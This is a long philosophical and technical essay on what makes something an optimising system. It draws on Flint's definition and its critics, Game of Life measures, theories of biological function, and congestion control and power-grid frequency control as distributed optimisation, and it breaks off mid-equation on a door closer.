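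Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if not. They call active behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition where the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but they don't consider it purposeful because its movement has no final condition. A gun isn't purposeful in itself either, since it can be fired at random as well as at a target. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in its own right, because signals from the target correct its course.

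The correction works by negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. Without enough damping, the correction can increase the error. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further the other way and finally miss the light. They noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

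This account differs from Flint's because it begins with an object that the observer has already separated from its surroundings. The torpedo has the purpose, and the ship is only its target. This is convenient for attribution, but it assumes the division that Flint doubts we can always make. The energy rule is also a problem. It classes a soaring bird as passive because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. By the same reasoning, the switch in a thermostat is passive because it controls current from the mains, although it does far more of the regulating than the heater.

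In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to state the idea, which he called directive correlation, without relying on feedback or energy. An anti-aircraft gun fits his definition well. The aircraft's present course affects both where it will be in ten seconds and, through the predictor, where the gun points. Over a range of possible courses, these two effects match, so the shell meets the aircraft. A lucky shot doesn't qualify, because the gun would have pointed the same way if the aircraft had taken another course. Sommerhoff's definition requires a response that we can distinguish from the conditions it has to match. When we can distinguish them, whatever produces the response is a natural candidate for the engine.

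Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, built on Sommerhoff's work in *The Structure of Science* (1961). One of his examples was body temperature, which stays roughly constant because several processes compensate for one another. Blood vessels in the skin can widen to lose heat, and glands can alter how much heat the body produces. Nagel required the controlling variables to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment doesn't fix the value of another at that moment. The laws of physics would allow wide blood vessels alongside any level of thyroid activity, and the two work together only because of how the body is organised.

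He meant this requirement to exclude a ball that settles at the bottom of a valley. The ball's position on the slope determines the force that brings it back, and there is no connection between them that we could cut. So the ball doesn't have two independent variables that compensate for each other. In a heated room, by contrast, we can cut the wire between the thermostat and the heater and let the heat supply vary separately from the temperature.

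Whether a system passes Nagel's test still depends on the choice of variables. The ball's position and velocity can vary independently, so someone who describes it by those two quantities could claim that it passes. The test also doesn't identify which part of a system is the engine. A tree's uptake of water through its roots and its loss of water through its leaves can vary separately, so the tree can pass even if Flint is right that it has no separate engine. The test does offer a way to distinguish a tree from a ball, whereas Flint's definition treats them as two examples of the same thing.

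### Objections to the definition

A later review of *The ground of optimization* found little new in its definition. Flint had noted that his target set is very close to what mathematicians call an attractor, a set of states towards which a system moves from a range of starting points, called the basin. The reviewer added that Flint's clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will head for the target anyway. The reviewer also thought the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which of them it is in, whereas a ball in a valley can only roll to the bottom of that valley. The reviewer argued that a definition without learning would put bacteria that spread an infection and runaway global warming in the same category as a dangerous AI.

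Other readers objected to the idea that the target set must be smaller than the basin. One of them imagined adding dummy dimensions to the description of a system, all of which reset to zero at every step. Each added dimension enlarges the basin but not the target set, so the system can be made to look like an arbitrarily powerful optimiser. Flint's insistence on physical arrangements partly answers this, since we can't add atoms to a room by describing it differently. But the same reader also mentioned a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. An 8-bit variable has 256 possible values and a 64-bit variable has about 18 billion billion, so the program looks far more powerful with the longer variable, although its task is no harder. He thought one might insist on the simplest description, but observers could still disagree about what is simplest.

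Counting physical arrangements can also give the wrong answer. A mushroom that grows in a sealed box of soil and air increases the entropy inside. The atoms can therefore be arranged in more ways with a mature mushroom in the box than with only spores, so by a plain count the target set is larger than the basin. To keep the mushroom as an example of an optimising system, we have to group arrangements by features that interest us, such as whether they contain a mushroom, and ignore the many ways heat can spread through the box.

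A related objection concerns the size of perturbations. Flicking a switch may be enough to turn off a powerful AI, and if that counts as a tiny perturbation, the AI looks very fragile. A reader argued that we can't measure perturbations usefully unless we already know which subsystem is doing the optimising. He preferred to define optimisation by the computation a system carries out, such as planning towards a goal. This objection is awkward for Flint, who wanted to identify optimising systems without first finding an optimiser. But it affects comparisons of robustness more than the basic definition, because we can still list the disturbances a system recovers from without ranking them by size.

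The same reader pointed out that someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, since they would always like to go faster. He suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which gives every state a score. Flint raised the common worry that one could then invent a utility function to fit any system, and he wanted to keep the idea that the system gets back on track after being pushed off. He later thought a version with scores might be possible if it also measured how tightly the system's path is constrained.

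**One-shot solvers.** Some programs solve an optimisation problem without making a guess and improving it. To minimise (x − 3)², a program can work out the slope, 2(x − 3), set it to zero and solve for x, which gives x = 3. No series of guesses moves into the target set from outside. When Flint asked why a definition that involves time should be an issue, the critic replied that the optimisation problem itself doesn't involve time, so it would be surprising if solving it had to. Another reader suggested treating the computer's starting state as the first point on a path, since even this program takes time to run. But if someone overwrites the slope halfway through, the program will give a wrong answer and won't correct it. The solver therefore optimises in the computer scientist's sense but lacks the robustness that Flint requires. This matters less for livers and thermostats, because what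 they regulate changes over time.

The temperature of a metal bar evens out from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone warms the middle, so the bar qualifies as an optimising system. It even seems more robust than an AI, because removing a speck of metal has almost no effect on the bar, while removing a speck of a computer may stop it working. Flint accepted a similar case, a black hole swallowing the matter around it, and said it showed that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. *Defining optimization* also accepts simple attractors as optimisers and calls this "boring optimization". Nagel's requirement would exclude the bar, because the flow of heat between two points depends directly on the difference in temperature. Accepting the bar under Flint's definition doesn't require us to find a part of it that does the optimising.

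Fragility can't be what makes something an engine. A critic who had at first liked the idea that the engine is the part we can't damage without ruining the result later thought of a counterexample. A well-built AI should keep working if one of its servers fails or some of its data becomes corrupted, and ideally even if its own code has small bugs. Yet the AI is still the engine, and the rest of the world is still its object. Flint agreed that we shouldn't rely on duality to detect an AI inside a system, and he hoped that people would build machines whose core returns to a stable state after damage. If a server fails while the AI is moving a vase, and the AI switches to a spare, the two still have different roles because the AI makes the repair and the vase plays no part in it.

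### Trying the measures in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar gave two of Flint's measures exact definitions in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented, takes place on an endless grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The same rules apply to an agent and its environment, because both are patterns of live and dead cells.

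To test a pattern, Krakovna and Kumar place it in a context, which is the state of the rest of the board. A pattern is robust for a property if the board eventually has that property in every context from a chosen set. The pattern's basin of attraction for that property is the set of all contexts in which this happens. They include any disturbance in the context from the start instead of altering the board during a run. For example, the context may contain a moving pattern that will crash into the tested pattern fifty steps later.

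Their examples correspond to Flint's:

| Flint's example | Pattern in the Game of Life | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Block, which stays still | No |
| Satellite in orbit | Glider, which travels across the board | No |
| Ball in a valley | Eater, which destroys gliders that hit it from the right direction | Yes |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | Mobile eater, which would look for patterns to destroy | Yes, but hypothetical |

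A collision can redirect a glider, and the glider doesn't return to its old path. By contrast, if the board contains only an eater and some gliders travelling towards it in the right direction, the eater will end up alone. This happens for many arrangements of gliders, so the eater is robust within that set of contexts. This is easy to test by placing a glider on the board and running the rules.

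At first, Krakovna and Kumar also treated an empty board as an optimising system, because small groups of live cells that can't sustain themselves soon disappear and leave the board empty again. They withdrew this example when they realised that the same reasoning would make every finite pattern an optimising system. Any finite pattern has empty space around it, and a small group of cells that can't sustain itself, if added far enough away, will die and leave the original pattern as it was.

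One reader didn't mind this result and compared it to two planets about to collide, twenty light years from Earth. They will crash whatever people on Earth do, so a universe with people in it is an optimising system for the crash. The reader suggested dividing such a universe into causally independent systems and studying each separately. This gives a modest rule for attribution. If changing what people do makes no difference to the collision, they don't bring it about, even though they belong to a system in which it reliably happens.

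Krakovna and Kumar first decide which cells are the agent and then ask how it behaves in different contexts, so their definition of robustness doesn't determine which part does the optimising. They also found no clearly correct way to measure the size of a property or of a set of contexts. One could count the patterns in either, count the live cells in those patterns, or measure how complex either is to describe. Without a limit on size, the definition becomes trivial, because any pattern is robust for a property so broad that every board has it from the start.

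They thought duality and retargetability were hard to tell apart, and defined only retargetability. A pattern is retargetable if, for each goal in some set, a small change produces a pattern that is robust for that goal, with the same contexts for every goal. A glider gun, which keeps firing gliders, can be aimed at any of the four quarters of the board. Turning it is a simple change to describe, although it alters many cells. They also considered a large pattern that works as a Turing machine, a general-purpose computer that reads its input from a tape. Writing a different number on the tape changes what the machine computes, and this is a small change by every measure they considered. The tape sets the target, as the dial does in a heated room, and the rest of the machine carries out the computation.

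Krakovna and Kumar suspected that robustness and retargetability may conflict. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, something in its surroundings may make that change by accident. If a stray glider alters the Turing machine's input tape, the machine will compute the wrong thing as competently as before. A thermostat with a dial that turns easily has the same weakness. It will hold the room at 20 degrees through a cold night, but if a child turns the dial to 28, it will hold the room at 28 instead.

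## What a part is for and what the whole achieves

A doctor describing what a liver does would mention toxins, proteins and digestion, but not the patient's salary, even though the patient couldn't earn it without a liver. Biologists similarly distinguish an organ's function from its other effects. The standard example in philosophy is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, though only the pumping seems to be its function.

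In 1959 the philosopher Carl Hempel explained the difference this way: circulation, unlike the heart's sound, is necessary for the "proper working" of the organism. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, replied that a thing in proper working order is just one that can perform its functions properly, so Hempel had explained functions in terms of functions. Later theories define a part's function either by its history or by what it contributes now. If one of them can distinguish pumping from thumping without circularity, it may also explain why income is the wrong objective for a liver.

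### Effects that explain why the part is there

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that Z is the function of a part if the part is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. On this account, the heart's function is to pump blood rather than to thump, because pumping is why the heart is there.

But an effect seems to come too late to explain its own cause. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, illustrates the puzzle with the zebra's stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. Selected-effects theories answer that zebras have stripes today because the stripes of earlier zebras kept flies away, and those zebras left more offspring. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), Karen Neander defines a part's proper function as the effect for which natural selection selected it. David Buller quotes a fuller definition of hers, which adds that the effect must have helped the organism's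 ancestors pass on their genes.

Ruth Millikan defends a broader version in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), one that also covers tools, words and customs. Very roughly, a thing has the proper function of doing a job if it is a copy of earlier things that did that job and it exists because they did it. It can also inherit a function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own job was to get something done by making things of that kind. Millikan's "because" refers to past causes, whereas she says Wright's does not.

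If a part's function comes from its history, the part can have a function that it fails to perform. Millikan's examples are a can opener that can't open cans and a diseased heart that can't pump. A definition based on what a part does now has trouble with such cases, because the broken part no longer performs its function.

As expected, pumping is a function of the heart under this theory and the heart's sound is not, because only pumping helped our ancestors survive. The theory also seems to rule out easily the liver's effect on income as a function. Fish had livers hundreds of millions of years before anyone had an income, so natural selection can't have favoured livers for that effect.

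Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, object that if a part's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for, we learn nothing from it about the present organism, because a part keeps that function even after it has stopped being useful. Cummins objects on the basis of the contractile vacuole, a small sac that single-celled organisms in fresh water use to get rid of excess water. Some of their marine relatives also have the sac, although their problem is losing water. Cummins concludes that an organism has the sac because its genes specify it, whatever the sac does. He accepts that natural selection can explain why organisms with such genes are still around, and this may be all that the theory of function as a product of selection needs.

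### Contributions to something the whole can do

Cummins starts from the whole system and something it can do. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker does a simpler task and the tasks fit together in a certain order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities we mention when we explain how the line makes cars. In general, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an explanation of the whole's capacity to do G, if the part can do F in that system and a good explanation of that capacity includes this fact.

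The heart therefore functions as a pump relative to an explanation of how the body transports food, oxygen and waste. Could it also function as a noise-maker? Cummins imagines an explanation of the "circulatory noise" of mammals, in which every vessel contributes its own sound and the heart supplies the throb. He thinks this is a poor use of the method, which is worth more when:

- the parts' abilities are much simpler than the ability we want to explain,
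- they are of a different type, and
- the parts need a complex organisation to produce the result.

Explaining a noise by smaller noises does badly on all of these criteria. But Cummins allows that if the heart's regular thump helped to explain some psychological capacity, calling the heart a noise-maker wouldn't sound odd.

To explain a person's capacity to earn a salary, we would mention a brain that can do the work, muscles that get the person to the office, and a liver that keeps the blood fit for both. This is a respectable analysis by Cummins's criteria, because clearing toxins is far simpler than earning money and very different from it, and a body needs a great deal of organisation to get from one to the other. So Cummins has to allow that the liver has a function relative to earning, and that it contributes to earning by performing that function.

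Cummins's definition, though, distinguishes what the part does from what the whole achieves. The liver's function is to clear toxins, whether we analyse it relative to earning or to staying alive. Saying that the liver optimises income attributes the whole's achievement to the part. On Cummins's account, we can say that the liver contributes to earning, but not that it optimises income. The account gives no grounds for choosing health over income as the achievement of the whole, because that choice depends on what we want to explain.

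Millikan thinks Cummins's account of function leaves out purpose. Clouds make rain as part of the water cycle, so on that account making rain is arguably their function, yet clouds aren't for anything.

Ernest Nagel and Christopher Boorse restrict the whole's achievements to its goals, meaning the conditions it keeps returning to when disturbed. For an organism, these are usually survival and reproduction. The heart's pumping contributes to survival, but its sound usually doesn't, although it can help a doctor detect disease, a point Cummins credits to a 1966 paper by Frankfurt and Poole. Cummins also mentions that adrenalin speeds up the metabolism and so helps overweight people lose harmful fat. He denies that this is a function of adrenalin, even though it is good for their health.

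Another problem with Nagel's own formula is that it treated a part's function as something the system couldn't do without that part. Cummins pointed out that his left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, even though his right kidney could do this alone. The removal test fails on kidneys for the same reason.

The goal account also has the implausible consequence that one of the liver's functions is to support a person's income. If goals are whatever a system steers back towards, then income is a goal for many people, because they look for another job when they lose one. The liver contributes to this as it contributes to everything else they do. We could count only survival and reproduction as goals, but then we would be choosing the goals ourselves, when the account was supposed to identify them from the system's behaviour.

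Mossio and colleagues want to find the relevant achievement in the organism's present organisation. On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

1. It contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system makes several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets the conditions, because its pumping keeps the body alive and the living body maintains the heart. Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, since the body doesn't make it, so they call it useful rather than functional. A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising wax and drawing in air, but it fails the third condition because everything in it contributes to one undivided pattern.

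They then distinguish primary functions, which belong to the most basic way the organism can maintain itself, from secondary ones, which belong to more complex ways. The nose has the primary function of warming and moistening air, and may have the secondary function of holding up glasses. The heart's sound may acquire a secondary function where doctors use it for diagnosis.

By the same reasoning, supporting an income could be a secondary function of the liver, because wages buy food, food maintains the body, and the body maintains the liver. This would apply only to money that helps to maintain the body, not to savings left unspent until their owner dies.

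| Account of function | Heart's pumping | Heart's sound | Liver's effect on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Function | By-product | By-product |
| Causal roles (Cummins) | Function, when explaining circulation | Function only if a good explanation uses it | Contribution, when explaining earning |
| Contribution to a goal | Function | Function only if it serves a goal, as in diagnosis | Function if earning counts as a goal |
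| Organisation (Mossio and colleagues) | Primary function | Possible secondary function | Possible secondary function, if wages maintain the body |

Only the selected-effects account rules out income as part of the liver's function without further conditions, and it does so largely because of timing. Early humans with working livers were well enough to find food, which helped them to have children. Natural selection therefore favoured the liver partly because it helped its owner to get food. Many people now get food by earning a salary. If people go on using money for another million years, supporting an income may become a selected effect too, even though the liver would be doing exactly what it does today.

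### Many effects on one causal chain

The liver clears toxins, which keeps the body healthy and so helps the person survive and reproduce. Natural selection favoured all these effects together because each led to the next, which leaves open the question of which one is the liver's function.

Philosophers have discussed this problem mostly in connection with the mind, where many hope to explain what a mental state is about by the function of the mechanisms that produce or use it. Their usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are mostly flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet from an air gun. If the function of the brain state that triggers the snap is to detect food, a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, but if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things, the frog's vision has worked perfectly and the frog has been unlucky.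 The frog's evolutionary history fits both descriptions, because ancestors that detected one generally detected the other. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that no earlier theory solves the problem and proposes a new theory.

Neander's solution is to assign each part the effect most specific to it. For the frog's visual system, that effect is picking out small, dark, moving things. Feeding the frog also requires a tongue, a stomach and nearby flies, so the visual system achieves it only along with other parts. On this view, the visual system makes no mistake when the frog snaps at a pellet. That is a strange result for anyone who thinks the frog was looking for food, and a rival answer starts from the fact that the rest of the frog needs food.

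Neander's rule gives a sensible answer for the liver. Every organ helps the body stay healthy and reproduce, so neither effect is specific to the liver. Even cleaning the blood is a job it shares with the kidneys. Turning ammonia into urea, which the kidneys then remove, is much closer to being specific to the liver. Income is too far along the chain of effects to count, and it would be even if people had earned wages for a million years. The rule therefore gives a better reason to exclude income than the fact that wages are recent.

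The function we assign to a part also affects what counts as a failure. The liver turns a small part of any dose of paracetamol, a common painkiller, into a poisonous compound, which it normally neutralises. After a large overdose, it runs short of the substance it needs to do this, and the compound damages the liver. The enzymes that make the compound have failed badly if their function is to protect health, but if their function is to alter foreign chemicals, they have done their usual work on an unusual quantity. A frog's eyes are in a similar position when they respond to a passing pellet as they would to a fly.

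To apply the rule, we still have to say which part we are asking about. The most specific effect differs between the whole liver, one of its cells and a single enzyme. But this requirement is modest, because anyone attributing optimisation has to name a part anyway.

### Subgoals and mediation

In some replies to Filan's essay, commenters look for a similar stopping point. One suggests relating the question to "natural subgoals", hoping that, since a subgoal is a computational notion, this might lead to a more computational account of optimisation. The idea is clear enough for a route-planning program, which may store "reach the bridge" as a step towards "reach the town". A liver stores no such steps, so to call clean blood a subgoal, we have to decide whose goal it serves. Health is a subgoal if the goal is wealth, and wealth may itself be a subgoal if the goal is reproduction. The commenter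 also doesn't define "natural", which has to exclude all the steps we wouldn't want to count.

Another reader appealed to mediation. The liver affects the bank balance by affecting health, so it is better to think of it as optimising health. (A volunteer paid to take part in a liver study is an exception.) This correctly moves the objective from the bank balance to something nearer the liver. However, the liver affects health by affecting the blood, which it does through chemical reactions in its cells. If we apply the rule at every step, we conclude that the liver optimises for its own immediate physical effects, which is true of anything.

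The reader saw this and wanted to balance mediation with a penalty for complicated descriptions. "Health" is a simple description for most people, while a full account of what the liver does would require a lot of new information. But a medical scientist may find the full account simple too, and it is clearly more accurate. A further comment framed the idea as compression, with health summarising what the liver aims at more compactly than a bank balance does. Like Oesterheld's preference for simpler goals, this favours health over income, but whether to prefer health to clean blood still depends on the vocabulary of the person describing the liver.

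Mediation and Neander's rule both move the function back along the chain towards the part. Neander's rule stops at an effect specific to the part, while mediation, the reader's proposal, stops where a more detailed description would require too much of the describer. Two people who agree on which organ they mean can therefore still disagree about its function under mediation, but they have much less room to do so under Neander's rule.

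### Having a function without optimising

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes what makes a state represent anything at all from what it represents. We should likewise separate the question of whether a part optimises from the question of what it optimises for. A theory of function can help with the second question, but it doesn't answer the first.

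The bottle cap optimises nothing, but it has a function on Millikan's account. A designer made it to keep the water in, and manufacturers kept copying it because earlier caps did so. Tooth enamel is a similar part of the body. It protects the tooth, and natural selection presumably favoured it for that reason, but mature enamel contains no living cells and can't grow back when it wears thin. A thermostat with a broken switch still has the function of regulating the room's temperature, and the diseased heart still has the function of pumping, though neither is performing its function.

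A part may also optimise without being for anything. Millikan imagines that scattered molecules accidentally form an exact double of a living person. She accepts that nothing in the double has a proper function, because it lacks the right history. Many people find this hard to believe, and she replies that the double's organs would merely look purposeful, as fool's gold looks like gold. Whether or not she is right about functions, the double's liver would clear its blood as well as the original's does, and if the original regulates anything, so does the double. A part's history therefore can't settle whether it is optimising now, even if it settles what the part is for.

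One of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, whose goal is to stay on its bottle. It has the same role as an ordinary cap, but it can cope with many more circumstances, including hostile ones such as someone trying to unscrew it.

Another reader suggested a test based on the part's internal workings. An optimiser must have a way to sense the state of a system, at least two possible responses that affect it, and a connection between the two that tends to improve the objective. An ordinary cap senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses the state of the blood but not the bank balance, and the reader noted that the first is a very poor proxy for the second.

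## Control loops and networks that optimise jointly

In a large network, thousands of components may each sense local conditions and respond by a simple rule, while the network solves a problem that no component represents. Engineers can often write down both the rules and the joint problem exactly, which leaves little doubt about what the parts do and makes it easier to ask which of them optimises.

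### Senders, links and prices

Most computers that send data over the internet follow the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which includes rules for how fast to transmit. Each sender adjusts its own rate without a central controller, speeding up gradually while its data get through and slowing down sharply at signs of congestion, such as lost packets. Routers along the way hold packets in queues and drop some when the queues get long.

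In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) analysed two families of rules that extend this pattern to large networks. They proved that the rates settle at the solution to an optimisation problem for the whole network. In the basic version, each sender has a utility function for its transmission rate, and the aim is to maximise the sum of these utilities without exceeding the capacity of any link.

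Low (2003), in *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms*, describes senders and routers as jointly carrying out a primal-dual algorithm for an optimisation problem. The senders adjust their rates, which are the primal variables, meaning the quantities to be solved for. The routers' queue management adjusts measures of congestion, which are the dual variables and act as prices for using each link.

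Suppose two senders share one link that can carry 3 units of data per second. A rate of x is worth log x to the first sender and 2 log x to the second. The link announces a price p per unit, which in practice would be a signal such as a delay and not money. The first sender does best where log x − px is greatest. The slope of this expression is 1/x − p, which is zero when x is 1/p. By the same reasoning, the second sender should send 2/p. After each round, the link adjusts its price by 0.2 times the excess demand:

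new price = old price + 0.2 × (total rate − 3)

| Round | Price | First sender's rate | Second sender's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.70 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At rates of 1 and 2, the total utility is about 1.39, using natural logarithms. This is the highest total for any division of the 3 units; an equal split would give about 1.22. Each sender's rate times the price always equals its weight, so the senders pay 1 and 2 and get capacity in the same proportion. According to the summary of Kelly's results in ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, the network shares its resources in proportion to what users choose to pay.

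No component holds the total utility. The first sender has only its own weight and the current price, and its rule would be the same if the second sender did not exist. The link has its capacity and a measurement of total traffic, but no information about the traffic's value to anyone. No component needs to store even an individual sender's utility, because a sender can follow its rule by dividing its weight by the price, without calculating a logarithm.

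We can therefore make three attributions, each with a different objective. Each sender behaves as if it were maximising its own utility minus what it pays. The link regulates traffic towards 3 units, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. The senders and the link together maximise the total utility. We shouldn't attribute this last objective to the first sender, because its own utility would rise if it took more than 1 unit, and only the price stops it. Removing that sender wouldn't end the optimisation either, since the second sender's rate would rise to 3, which is the best result for the one sender left.

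*Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang, Low and colleagues, 2007) calls this view "network as an optimizer" and points out that one problem can be divided among components in many ways. In the example, the link sets a price and the senders choose their rates. A coordinator could instead give each sender 1.5 units and have it report how much a little more capacity would be worth. The first sender would report 0.67 per unit and the second 1.33, so the coordinator would move capacity to the second until the two values matched. They match at rates of 1 and 2, the same rates that the link's price produces.

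We therefore can't infer from the final rates which arrangement produced them, but we can find out by intervening. If someone sends the first sender a false price, its rate will change under the first arrangement but not under the second, where it doesn't use a price to set its rate. The mathematical problem doesn't specify how to divide the network into parts, as Chiang and colleagues emphasise when they call layering "a human engineering effort". But once engineers have built a network in one of these ways, there is a fact about what each component does.

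The engineers who first wrote TCP used rules of thumb and were not trying to maximise a sum of utilities. Later researchers inferred from the protocols the utility functions that would explain them. This is as-if optimisation, meaning behaviour that fits the maximisation of some quantity that nothing in the system need represent or compute.

### A power grid as part of the algorithm

The generators in an alternating-current grid all turn at nearly the same frequency, which is 60 cycles per second (60 Hz) in North America. If people use more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Governors at the power stations normally respond within tens of seconds by changing the turbines' output. A slower, central system then brings the frequency back to 60 Hz.

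*Design and Stability of Load-Side Primary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Zhao, Topcu and colleagues, 2013) examines whether the loads, the devices that use the power, could help control the frequency. It describes a demonstration in 2006 and 2007 in which 200 household appliances cut their consumption when the frequency dropped below 59.95 Hz. A clothes dryer, for example, switched off its heating element but kept tumbling.

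Cutting consumption inconveniences people, and more so for some uses than for others. Zhao and colleagues therefore posed an optimisation problem: after a sudden change in supply or demand, adjust the loads to balance the grid again at the lowest total cost to their users. They derived a primal-dual algorithm for this problem and compared it with a standard simplified model of a grid, in which three things happen at once:

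1. Each generator speeds up or slows down in proportion to the surplus or shortage of power at its location, divided by its inertia.
2. The flow along each line changes in proportion to the difference in frequency between its two ends.
3. Each controllable load changes its consumption according to the frequency at its own location.

The first two follow from the physics of generators and power lines. Zhao and colleagues found that, with the right step sizes, they are also steps of the algorithm. A generator's step size is one divided by its inertia, and a line's step size depends on its electrical properties. The grid already carries out these two steps, so engineers only have to add the third.

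Frequency does the job that the price did on the internet link. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small grid loses 3 megawatts (MW) of supply. Motors on the grid naturally draw 3 MW less for each 1 Hz drop in frequency. One controllable load is set to cut 4 MW per Hz, and another, whose users mind cuts less, is set to cut 8 MW per Hz. The frequency falls by 0.2 Hz, at which point the motors draw 0.6 MW less, the first load 0.8 MW less and the second 1.6 MW less, making up the 3 MW. If the two controllable loads had cut 1.2 MW each, the total would have been the same, but their users' combined cost would have been about 12 per cent higher, assuming costs that match the loads' settings.

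Zhao and colleagues proved that their model reaches the optimal loads from any starting state, although the loads do not communicate with one another. The model assumes small disturbances and lines that lose no power. They also simulated a 68-bus test grid in more detail, where a bus is a point where lines, generators and loads meet, and the simulation converged too. The frequency in the example settles at 59.8 Hz, so the slower central system still has to bring it back to 60 Hz.

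This seems to make the generators part of the optimiser. In a computer simulation of the algorithm, some lines of code would update the frequencies, and we would readily count those lines as part of the optimiser. A generator's rotor carries out the same update, so it seems arbitrary to leave it out because it is made of steel, or because engineers call the generators part of the "plant", their word for whatever a controller acts on.

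But the rotor and the loads contribute differently, as we can see by changing each of them. A heavier rotor slows the change in frequency but doesn't affect its final value. If the second load's setting rises from 8 to 13 MW per Hz, the frequency falls by only 0.15 Hz, and every load's share of the cut changes. So the loads' settings help determine the target, while the rotor's inertia affects only how the system reaches it. The motors are harder to classify, because they are part of the physics but their response also affects the final frequency.

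Later work has extended the idea. *Optimal load-side control for frequency regulation in smart grids* (2014) uses the grid's dynamics as part of a primal-dual method and acknowledges that it draws on congestion control. *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* (2016) shows that local frequency measurements are enough to reach a global optimum for a wider class of generators and loads. In *Distributed Frequency Control with Operational Constraints, Part I* (2017), the controllers and the physics each carry out part of a single update.

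Physical dynamics don't always match the steps of an optimisation algorithm. *Optimal frequency regulation in nonlinear power networks including turbine-governor dynamics* (2015) notes that a turbine's own dynamics determine how its power output changes, so a designer can't prescribe those changes as a step of the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues also had some freedom in choosing the problem. They assumed that the cost function for motors and similar loads rises with the square of the frequency deviation, which makes the motors' natural response the optimal one.

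### Letting the plant supply the answers

In the grid, the physics happens to match part of an algorithm. Feedback optimisation, a newer branch of control theory, deliberately connects an algorithm to a plant. In *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, Bianchin and Van Scoy (2025) say the usual method is to take an established optimisation algorithm and replace unknown quantities with measurements. They list communication networks, power systems, transport and industrial processes among its uses.

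A heated room can illustrate the recipe. Suppose the room settles at the outdoor temperature plus 10 degrees for each kilowatt of heating. The owner wants a temperature T near 20 degrees but also wants to save power, so the cost of running the heater at u kilowatts is

(T − 20)² + 25u²

The slope of this cost with respect to power is 20(T − 20) + 50u. To calculate T for a given u, a program would need to know the outdoor temperature. A feedback controller instead reads T from a thermometer, puts it into the formula for the slope, and turns the heater up or down accordingly. If it is 5 degrees outside, the heater settles at 1.2 kilowatts and the room at 17 degrees. If it is 0 degrees outside, they settle at 1.6 kilowatts and 16 degrees, with no change to the controller.

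The controller still needs the figure of 10 degrees per kilowatt. *Timescale Separation Through the Lens of Operator Theory* (2026) describes the same division in general terms. The controller has the sensitivity of the plant's steady state to changes in input, but not the steady state itself, and uses the plant's current state instead. This is only an approximation while the room is still warming up, so controllers of this kind usually have to work much more slowly than the plant.

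Here the room replaces a line of code that would have calculated its temperature, so, as with the rotor, we could count it as part of the algorithm. However, the room responds to a kilowatt the same way whatever the owner wants. If power becomes more expensive and the 25 in the cost rises to 50, someone has to change the controller, and then the heater will settle at 1 kilowatt and the room at 15 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside. That is a good reason to attribute the pursuit of this trade-off to the controller, even though it relies on the room for part of the calculation.

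Connecting an algorithm to a plant can also turn selection into control. In *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous via Hybrid Feedback Optimization* (2026), a gradient-descent algorithm sends its guesses to a satellite as commands before converging, so a poor guess affects the real satellite.

Bianchin and Van Scoy proved that, for a broad class of algorithms, such a controller can exactly follow an optimum that keeps moving only if it contains a model of how the disturbance varies over time. If the outdoor temperature rises and falls every day, a heating controller without a model of the daily cycle will always be slightly off. The model may be written in different coordinates from the disturbance, so someone reading the controller's equations might not recognise it.

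Their example of a balancing robot shows why it matters which objective we attribute. The robot stands on two wheels, and its sensor measures how fast it is tilting but not how far it has tilted. In their simulation, a conventional controller brought the measured speed to zero but left the robot leaning. Their own method used a model of the robot to estimate the missing angle and brought it upright. An observer who saw only the conventional controller's speed readings might have said that it was keeping the robot upright, but it was only keeping the tilt from changing.

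### Controllers without sensors

In all of these examples, a rule turns a measurement into an action. The control theorist Jan Willems doubted that control always works this way. In the standard picture, sensors measure a plant, a processor computes a response, and actuators carry it out. Willems (1997), in *On Interconnections, Control, and Feedback*, contrasts this with an automatic door closer.

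A door closer contains a spring, which pulls the door shut, and a damper, which resists motion so that the door doesn't slam. If M is the mass of the door and m the mass of the closer, Willems's simplified model of the two together is

(M + m) × acceleration + D × speed + K × opening angle = outside push

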